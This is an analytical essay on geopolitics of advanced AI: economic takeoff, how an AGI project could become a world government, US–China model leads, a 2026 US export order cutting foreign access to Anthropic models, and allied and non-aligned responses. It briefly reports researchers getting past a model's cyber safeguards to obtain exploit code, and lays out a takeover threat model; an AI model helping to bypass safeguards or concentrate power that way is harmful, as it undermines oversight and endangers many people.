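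Davidson gives an example of two countries on the same growth path, one with an economy 50% larger than the other's. At 3% annual growth, the smaller country is 14 years behind. If growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, and the smaller country is still 14 years behind, the gap is seven doublings, which makes the larger economy 128 times the size of the smaller one.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with each other and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could leave the others behind. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and he thinks the United States might get there alone through its lead in AI. Britain's share of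 world output rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, roughly eightfold. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 70%.

How far a leading country pulls ahead depends heavily on what other countries do. Suppose a country with 25% of world output starts doubling its output every year, while the rest of the world takes three years to double. If world output starts at 100 units, after three years the country's output has grown from 25 to 200 units and the rest of the world's from 75 to 150. The country's share of world output passes half after about 2.4 years and 90% after about 7.

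Now suppose the others don't grow for one year and then start doubling every year too. In that first year the country grows from 25 to 50 while the others stay at 75, so its share rises from 25% to 40%. Its share then stays at 40% because everyone is growing at the same rate. The country can take over the world economy only if it keeps growing faster than the others.

A one-year delay could still be decisive if growth kept accelerating, because the leader would reach each faster rate a year before anyone else. If output eventually doubled every month and the rest of the world were still a year behind on the same path, the leader would be twelve doublings ahead and have more than 99.9% of world output.

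Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that other countries can copy the leader. AI supplies thinking, but production also needs workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would make a lot of money by helping German manufacturers build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban such sales, and Chinese companies might win the customers instead. Davidson therefore thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to hold back authoritarian states.

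Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that copying would be too slow to matter, because people reverse-engineer products at human speed. If AI were driving the leader's progress at 100 times the normal rate, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and a robot that took a rival a few months to copy would be obsolete by the time the copy was ready. Spying would also get harder, because few humans would know anything worth stealing. Davidson answered that rivals would have their own AI, which should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with a working example. Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold for countries with similarly good AI, but he expects most countries not to have it in time.

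They also disagreed about companies that the leader can't easily replace. Davidson's example was ASML, which makes machines that every manufacturer of the most advanced chips needs. He argued that ASML could demand a large share of the profits and, if the leader refused, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent leader could steal ASML's designs, buy the company, or pay its suppliers to switch sides, and then build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson replied that such companies already guard against theft by keeping secrets on offline computers and in their employees' heads. He added that ASML's production depends on many years of deliveries from its suppliers, so bypassing ASML would take many months. But he accepted that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the leader could stop anyone else from building superintelligence for years,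 because there would be no runner-up.

Export controls already weaken ASML's position in this way by stopping it from selling its most advanced machines to China, the most likely runner-up. Davidson has the better argument about copying as long as followers are only months behind and progress is not many times faster than today. Kokotajlo would probably be right if one project reached 100 times the normal speed while everyone else was still near it. They disagree largely about how long that situation could last. Davidson expects the burst of progress from better software to slow down, after which followers would get similar AI and might have years to catch up in factories and robots. Kokotajlo expects factories to multiply so quickly that the leader would be out of reach by then.

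Even a country with most of the world's output might not control the others. Winter-Levy pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times Russia's and about 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson acknowledged this gap in his argument and gave two answers. The first was that a country could use its lead to claim the resources of the solar system. Since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, that country would control nearly everything in the long run, even if North Korea kept its territory. He also expected such a country to find a way to disarm its rivals eventually, but in that case it would still need a military advantage, which economic growth would help it gain.

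### How the first AGI project could become a government

The political route does not require anybody to plan world domination. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI, whether a company, a government or a group of governments, could become the world's government in practice:

1. The project builds AGI and knows how to make it follow instructions.
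2. It has to decide whose instructions those are. The obvious choice is its own governing board, which would then control the AGI and every system the AGI helped to build.
3. An intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence.
4. Superintelligence gives the project abilities that nobody else has. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, outmanoeuvre governments, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
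5. Unless other states act quickly, there comes a moment when the project decides what happens next for the world. It could give power away, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

Forethought does not say how probable this is, though it considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely. The outcome would depend on how fast the explosion was, how long it lasted, how far the project could get without outside suppliers, and who ran the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state has an army and can monitor the company or take it over. No higher authority could do that to a government project, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless they got a copy of the model. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, since it would have more military power and might include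 the whole chip supply chain. Allies that joined could keep the project from becoming one government's dictatorship, but they would give up much of their power to check it from outside.

The second step is the most convincing, because somebody has to decide how an AI system behaves, and companies already do this for the models they sell. The fourth step is much weaker. Fearon thinks AI can't disarm other powers without bloodshed, and if he is right, the project could not govern Russia or China. It might still have great power over states without nuclear weapons, and over anything it claimed in space.

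Forethought writes that the project could "strategically manoeuvre", meaning that it could get other states to comply without force. It might use superhuman persuasion, although Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could get huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. The project might instead offer medicines, economic growth and protection that other governments could not get elsewhere. That would be a strong form of hegemony, but it would fall short of Bostrom's standard as long as those governments could still refuse or find another supplier.

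### How quickly followers catch up, and what would make a lead last

Each route takes time, so the leader has to stay ahead long enough to build the weapons, factories or authority it needs. Current leads are short. Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, even though the United States has far more AI computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that it has roughly 16 times as much as China, while Epoch AI estimates about seven times.

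Chinese companies stay this close partly by relying on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how they train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and learn from published research, gossip and espionage. The article estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 to 7. By that estimate, stopping the copying would roughly double the American lead but not make it permanent. There are early signs that restrictions can have an effect. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu delayed new models after losing access to advanced chips.

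Followers also include countries that don't build leading models. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A German or Brazilian manufacturer can download an open-weight model and run it without permission from the US or Chinese government, which supports Davidson's view that many countries will have good AI of their own.

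Price competition makes it harder for a leader to keep the profits. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which AI models built an online coffee shop. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, and most of the models built a fully working site. Polsia, an American start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem, so the best model still has an advantage. But an American company could charge monopoly prices only for work that the second-best models can't do.

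A lag measured in months can understate the gap in capability, however. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag of open-weight models corresponded to 8 points on its capability index. At the index's usual recent pace of about 14 points a year, four months would amount to less than 5 points. The comparison is rough because new models arrive in jumps, but it suggests that the leading models were improving faster than before. If that continued, followers could stay four months behind and still fall further behind in capability.

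The American lead may also be larger than public models suggest. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from, which ChinaTalk expects could preserve or even widen the real gap. A company that used its best AI only for its own research would be even harder to follow. Kokotajlo has in mind a situation closer to this than to anything visible in public rankings.

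A lead is probably temporary if followers stay about seven months behind while progress is steady. It could become lasting if the lag grew with each generation of models, or if progress accelerated so much that seven months brought decades' worth of advances. While the leader needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, the governments that control them can demand a share of the benefits. A leader that could make its own chips, and had models nobody else could study, would be much harder to bargain with. Against a nuclear power, even that leader would need a way to prevent retaliation.

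The American lead is not decisive today by these tests, but American policy has no agreed test of its own. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that he asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it slowed down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian infers from their policies that they want the largest lead possible. A government with that goal would keep racing whether its lead was seven months or seven years, and its rivals would have little reason to believe it would ever stop.

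## How allies respond to a leader they depend on

Britain, Japan, Germany and other American allies get their best AI from American companies and rely on American forces to help defend them. They also provide machines, chips and customers that those companies would struggle to replace, so an American-led coalition needs them to keep following. The clearest evidence of how they behave under pressure is their response when the American government cut foreigners off from two of the world's most capable models in June 2026.

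### Bandwagoning, balancing and hedging

A state that faces a much stronger one can join it (bandwagoning) or build power against it (balancing). In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that balancing was much more common. He also found that states balance against threats, which depend not only on a state's power but also on how close it is, how well equipped it is to attack, and how aggressive it seems. During the Cold War, most of Western Europe sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, because the Soviet army was nearer. An ally can therefore follow one power to balance against another, as Japan does when it buys American AI partly out of fear of China.

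Governments that can't match a leader's army can still use diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to frustrate the leader's plans. Robert Pape called this soft balancing in a 2005 article. One of his examples was Turkey's refusal in 2003 to let American ground troops invade Iraq from its territory. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth objected that many such cases are ordinary disagreements, and that most Turks simply opposed the war. The term is useful only when a state acts to limit the leader's power.

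Hedging means keeping ties to both sides while preparing to stand alone. It takes more resources than following, because the state makes preparations it may never need, but it takes fewer than open balancing and is less provocative.

In AI, an ally bandwagons when it buys American models, hosts American data centres and copies American export controls. It balances when it builds models good enough to replace American ones, alone or with other countries. It would be soft balancing if it delayed deliveries of chipmaking machines to gain a say in American policy. A German ministry hedges when it uses an American model every day but keeps a French or open-weight one ready on its own servers.

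### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder explained in a 1984 article why allies often hedge. An ally fears that its partner will fail to support it (abandonment) or drag it into a conflict it doesn't care about (entrapment). Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A loyal ally is harder to abandon but easier to drag into a fight, while an ally that keeps its distance gives its partner less reason to help.

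With AI, abandonment could mean losing access to a model that a country's banks and hospitals use to find flaws in their software. Entrapment could mean being hurt by an economic fight between Washington and Beijing. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, after American officials had objected to its Chinese chief executive. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. China responded to the takeover by blocking exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers ran short of parts.

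Snyder expected the fear of abandonment to be stronger in allies that depend heavily on their partner. This describes most American allies, which could find another software supplier more easily than another country willing to defend them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than human experts, and limited access to selected customers. These included organisations in more than 15 countries, which used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to GMA News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Japan's three biggest banks were trying to get access, and the country's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called the search for vulnerabilities a "race against time", according to Jiji Press's *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026).

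On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the letter required American permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the rule covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The rule made no exception for Canada, Britain, Japan or any other ally.

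Earlier American controls covered the chips and tools behind AI. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking people when they logged in would not have been enough, because many companies build a model into their own software, and a foreign employee's request might reach it indirectly. The shutdown gave American customers the same interest as foreign ones in getting the order lifted.

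The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. According to Anthropic, the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order cut off allies without denying attackers much.

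On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

Foreign users waited longer for access to Mythos. In mid-July, Euronext carried a report that large British banks still had no date for access, while the British branches of some American banks already had it. In September, Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider cited by Techzine, the UK's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had been one of the first foreign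 bodies to test the original Mythos.

The order also affected how other companies released models. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the administration had approved. In July, CNBC cited two people who said that officials were now deciding who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. The criteria for choosing organisations were unpublished (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In October it was still unclear whether the government's framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). An ally therefore can't know what would trigger another cut-off or how to avoid one, and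 this uncertainty matters more for planning than the 18 days.

### What allied governments said and did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He connected the episode to trade. More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, and he wants to double exports to other countries within a decade.

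Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the United States should explain itself. She also said that the Japanese government and some financial institutions still had the same usage rights under an agreement with the US Treasury, according to Diario Libre's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE. UU. por restricciones de uso* (2026). She then met executives from OpenAI, another American supplier.

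The European Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the order a further reason for Europe to strengthen its own technology. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also raised technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to am.ee (2026).

President Emmanuel Macron of France responded in almost every way available to an ally, as Newsday (2026) reported from the G7 summit that began three days after the order. He was glad that Washington recognised the danger of advanced models, but he called the order "strictly nationalist". He pleaded for access, warned that American companies could lose value if their products could be switched off like a light, and promised more money for French AI. The leaders also discussed a way around the ban for "trusted partners", which might be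 countries or companies. Several raised the idea with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over dinner.

These governments mostly asked for access and promised to spend more at home, and they kept joining American projects. On 25 June, with both models still unavailable to nearly all foreigners, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain grouping, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. A State Department representative said there that American dominance and the protection of critical technology were compatible. The allies' behaviour fits hedging much better than balancing. It also required little of them at this stage, because promises of future spending are easy to make and the models were available again in under three weeks.

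Public opinion gives these governments room to hedge. The Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025. In Canada, 59% named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, and 55% named it as their country's most important ally. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. Across 25 countries, including the United States, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. These answers predate the June order, so the distrust they reflect had other causes, such as tariffs and talk of annexing Canada.

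### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

The United States has cut off a close ally from a powerful technology before. In 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would work together on the atomic bomb and that neither would use it against anyone without the other's consent. British scientists helped build it at Los Alamos. In August 1946, Congress, unaware of the agreement, passed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country.

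Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that autumn that he wanted a British bomb so that none of his successors would be talked to the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him. In January 1947, a small group of ministers decided to build one. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Washington, the two countries signed an agreement that restored nuclear cooperation, which continues today.

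Britain tried bargaining before it had a bomb. In January 1948 it gave up its right to veto American use of the bomb and let the United States take two years' supply of the Congolese uranium they had been sharing. In exchange it got limited technical information, which turned out to be of little use. It did much better ten years later, when it had its own weapons designs to offer. This is the best historical argument for national AI programmes, since a country with something of its own to offer may get better terms from the leader even if it never catches up.

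The 1946 case also shows that a private promise between leaders may be worth little. Roosevelt's promise did not bind Congress, and Katayama's agreement with the Treasury might not bind a later administration, or even the Commerce Department.

Still, the comparison fails in several respects. The McMahon Act was a law that ended most cooperation for twelve years, while the June order was a letter that the government withdrew after 18 days. No American company lost customers in 1946, whereas Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users to win back. Britain also had nowhere else to buy a bomb in 1947, while anyone can now download a Chinese model that is only months behind.

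AI models also become outdated faster than nuclear weapons. Britain's first bomb could destroy a city however good American bombs became, but a model that can find last year's software flaws may be little help against an attacker whose model finds newer ones. An ally that built its own AI would therefore have to keep spending to stay near the front. Britain could also build its own reactors and enrich its own uranium, whereas most allied AI programmes run on Nvidia chips, so a country that wants to replace American models for fear of a cut-off may still have to ask Washington for the hardware.

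### What allies can bargain with

The allies' strongest bargaining asset is the chip supply chain, which runs through Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the British government in the House of Lords, described a strategy of building "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The Netherlands already has such a technology in ASML's chipmaking machines. But if ASML stopped selling them to American chipmakers and to TSMC, existing factories would keep working and American data centres would lose no chips. The harm would come months or years later, when manufacturers needed new production lines. ASML's most advanced machines also contain a light source made in California, so Washington could stop their production in return.

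Withholding memory would take effect faster, because every new AI chip needs it and it is already scarce. South Korea could slow American expansion within months. But South Korea depends on American troops to deter North Korea, and Taiwan is even more dependent, since it would be threatening the only country likely to help defend it against China. A fight over access to a model would do both countries serious harm. This is the dependence Snyder describes, and it would make their leverage weaker in a crisis than it appears.

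Skilled people are another asset, though governments don't control them. Several prominent Anthropic staff, including co-founder Chris Olah, were born abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). A lasting rule against foreign researchers using their own employer's models would give them a good reason to leave, and allied countries could offer them jobs. Their departure would hurt American companies only if the new jobs came with comparable computing power.

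Allied customers may be easier to use as leverage. American companies need foreign revenue to pay for their data centres, and they can lobby Washington. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argues in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that Europe can't build models to rival Mythos or Fable 5. He wants Europe to secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment, backed by credible threats over trade. A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the American government whatever it had promised customers, so Europe would have to direct its threats at Washington.

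A host government could take over a data centre on its soil, but the chips would be of limited use without a good model to run on them. Röttger's plan also needs sites with enough electricity, and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that German power generation has fallen back to its 1985 level.

An American order can end allies' access within hours, while most allied countermeasures take months and hurt other allies too. The allies' assets are therefore more useful for negotiating terms in advance than for punishing a cut-off. Using them would also cause unequal losses among the allies. If the Netherlands threatened an embargo to restore access for all of Europe, ASML would lose sales while every European country benefited, which is the public-goods problem Kindleberger described. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the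 United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some technological independence. To act together, they would have to agree on which country makes the threat and how the others compensate that country.

### What allied AI programmes have cost and produced

Allied governments have bought some computing power, but not much by American standards. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. JUPITER, which the EU and Germany paid for, cost about €500 million and has about 24,000. Their combined total is about half a percent of the number of AI chips Nvidia will make in 2026. In 2024, Canada announced a plan to spend C$2 billion on AI computing. Canada and the EU are willing to put billions more into data centres, chip factories and alternatives to American models, according to *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (Hendrix,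 2026).

The French company Mistral is the main European alternative. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion, while investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026. Geiping says Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and no allied programme has produced a model that could replace Mythos 5.

Many "sovereign AI" projects don't try to replace American technology. Governments often buy them from Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford HAI report which found that such offers frequently repackage dependence on American technology. The customer gets more control over where its data is stored and whose law applies to it, but the chips and software are still American. Even the legal control is limited when the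 seller is American. Computer Weekly reported that the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, warned in January 2026 that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services must obey US law, so American authorities can demand data stored in Britain. Storing data locally also gives little protection against an American export ban.

More modest programmes may be better value. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so Britain learned about the model before almost any other country. The European Commission and ENISA plan to finish building a secure platform for testing advanced models by the end of 2026. Expertise in testing gives American companies a reason to share their models, although it did not get either body access to Mythos 5.1.

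Most countries settle for a backup because matching American AI alone would cost more than it saves. Suppose a country has a one in ten chance each year of losing American AI, and that this would cost it €20 billion. Its expected loss is €2 billion a year. A weaker system that could do half the work would save €1 billion a year on average, so it would be worth building at €500 million a year. A national model as good as the American ones would save the full €2 billion but cost €10 billion a year. If ten such countries built one together, each would pay €1 billion a year and save €2 billion, a net gain twice that of a separate backup.

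Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants something like this, an "Airbus moment" in which European countries invest jointly in models, chip design and efficient computing. However, Airbus took decades to catch up with Boeing, and aircraft improve more slowly than AI. Partners in a joint AI project would also have to trust the host country, since it could abandon them just as the current leader could.

### When allies follow, hedge or break away

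Allies will probably keep following the United States as long as they fear China more than they fear it and can count on American technology. The United States could make following more attractive, without giving up much, by publishing its criteria for access and giving notice before restricting it. Allies might want more, such as votes in a joint project, but even a clear rule would let a bank in London or Tokyo judge what it could safely build on an American model.

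Hedging makes sense for allies while American AI is better than the alternatives but access to it is uncertain. Another short cut-off would probably increase spending on backups without changing any alliance. A backup's value depends on how far it lags behind the best American models. If those models improved so fast that a six-month-old system was nearly useless for cyber defence, a second-best model would offer little protection, and allies would have to choose between obeying the United States and a much more expensive joint effort.

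An ally needs both a grievance and a substitute for what the leader provides before it can break away. France left NATO's military command in 1966, six years after testing its own nuclear bomb, and even then it stayed in the alliance. An American ally would need acceptable AI from somewhere else and enough confidence in its own defences to risk American anger. A long cut-off from American AI or direct threats might push it towards breaking away. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. Walt thought hostile intentions of this kind turned a protector into a threat.

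The United States' bargaining position will improve over time if it can move the supply chain to its own territory. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and each new American factory reduces what Taiwan could withhold. Allies that want guaranteed access have a good reason to ask for it while American companies still need their machines and memory chips.

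## How other states choose between the American and Chinese groupings

Most countries have no chipmaking machines to withhold and no American promise to defend them. Few could build a leading AI model, so they have to get the technology from somebody else. Both leading powers now offer them a grouping to join. The United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chains behind AI, in December 2025. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, a year after proposing it. A hegemon needs followers beyond its allies, so these countries' choices give some idea of how far either power could set rules for the world.

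### What Pax Silica's members promise and receive

The first signatories of Pax Silica were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. Washington seems to choose members for what they can supply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) lists energy and capital from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), minerals from Australia and telecoms equipment from Sweden.

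India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, bringing engineers and a growing minerals industry. It had objected to an export rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, that placed it in a second tier of countries that would stay at least a generation behind the best AI. The Trump administration dropped that rule, and Pax Silica has no such tiers.

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in the last week of June, along with Germany, the Netherlands and Greece, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Although the June access order was still in force, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty.

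Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* creates no legal duties. It is a short list of shared aims, with no secretariat, votes, budget or penalties. Its signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", which gives a member no grounds for a legal complaint if Washington cuts it off.

The AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 governments signed at June's Pax Silica meeting, is a separate and even looser document. Some of its signatories have not joined Pax Silica. The statement, officially titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, expresses support for regulation that encourages innovation, and for joint work on energy, minerals and chips.

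The benefits of membership are modest so far. Members can use a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products, though the Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appear ineligible to join the consortia that sell them. Pax Pass, a scheme to speed AI-related cargo through Panama, is at the pilot stage. Investors from Japan, Singapore and the UAE may invest in a common fund. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean finds few tangible results and warns that the grouping will lose relevance without real projects.

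In November ten members went a little further. At a "founders retreat", they signed the San Francisco Declaration, which defines the sensitive technologies and infrastructure they mean to protect, and agreed to set up working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories as the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed, so the signatories do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most important chipmaking machines. The other members may join later.

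### What WAICO's members sign up to

WAICO is a more conventional international organisation, with a Council of member states that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state may join. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed at the end of the month. By November there were 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

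The organisation's powers are mostly for helping countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes three priorities: training people in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonising technical standards. None of these functions involves inspecting laboratories or limiting what members build.

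China has no veto under the voting rule. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and if only those 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision that China opposed.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Two of the three members could then meet and make early decisions for an organisation that dozens of others expect to join. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, before any other signatory, so China will almost certainly be present when the Council adopts its first rules.

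China's influence in WAICO will depend more on resources than on votes. China hosts the headquarters in Shanghai and will probably provide most of the money, and no other member has comparable models or chips. At the conference where WAICO was launched, China offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). A ministry that learns to use Chinese models on Chinese cloud services may adopt Chinese standards even if WAICO never votes on them.

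Many of China's models are open-weight, so states can use much of what China offers without joining WAICO. They therefore give up little whether they join or not.

### Who has joined which grouping

The table shows the 21 Pax Silica signatories that The National named in late June and the 37 WAICO signatories that SESEC lists.

| Region | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Japan, **Kazakhstan**, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, **Kazakhstan**, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
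| Middle East | Israel, Qatar, UAE | Iran, Oman |
| Europe | EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Americas | Argentina, Costa Rica, United States | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Africa | None | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |

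As of mid-September, Kazakhstan was the only state known to be in both the American and Chinese groupings, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Canada and Mexico are in neither, although they are America's neighbours and two of its largest trading partners.

### Why a state might join both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that the Kazakh government hopes Pax Silica will bring investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure. In Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan has long borders with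 China and Russia and sells minerals that the United States wants, so it has good reasons to stay on good terms with all three.

States can hedge by joining both groupings, since neither demands much of its members. Having a second supplier would help if Washington cut off foreign users again, as it has done once already. China may not be a dependable supplier either. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

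A country that deals with both sides can also get them to bid against each other. In the 1950s India obtained three large steelworks this way, one each from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain.

The United States is considering whether to forbid this. The same Reuters report, from August, describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Officials wrote in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with joining initiatives whose expectations conflicted with America's. Reuters could not determine when the letter would be sent or whether officials would change it first.

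An American ultimatum to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO would work on some countries and backfire on others. Suppose Pax Silica is worth 5 to a country and WAICO is worth 3. The country would prefer to be in both, but if forced to choose it will keep Pax Silica, as Washington wants. If the values are reversed, Washington loses a partner it could have kept. Something like this happened in 1956, when the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam, partly because Egypt had bought Soviet-bloc arms and recognised Communist China. The Soviet Union helped pay for the dam instead.

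Pax Silica, the American grouping, still offers too few benefits for its members to fear exclusion. Most WAICO members have even less to fear, because they never joined Pax Silica and would lose nothing.

### Whether the world is dividing into blocs

Only one of about sixty member countries belongs to both groupings, which looks like strong evidence of blocs. Around 70% of people live in a country that has joined one or the other. WAICO's members have about 40% of the world's population, according to national figures, though SESEC cites a Chinese estimate of nearly half. Pax Silica's members have about a third, if the whole EU is included.

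Most countries have joined neither grouping. Pax Silica's 25 signatories are 24 countries and the EU, and WAICO has 38 countries. Kazakhstan is in both, so the two groupings include 61 countries, leaving 132 of the UN's 193 members outside. Even if the EU's signature counts for all its members, at least 110 countries remain outside.

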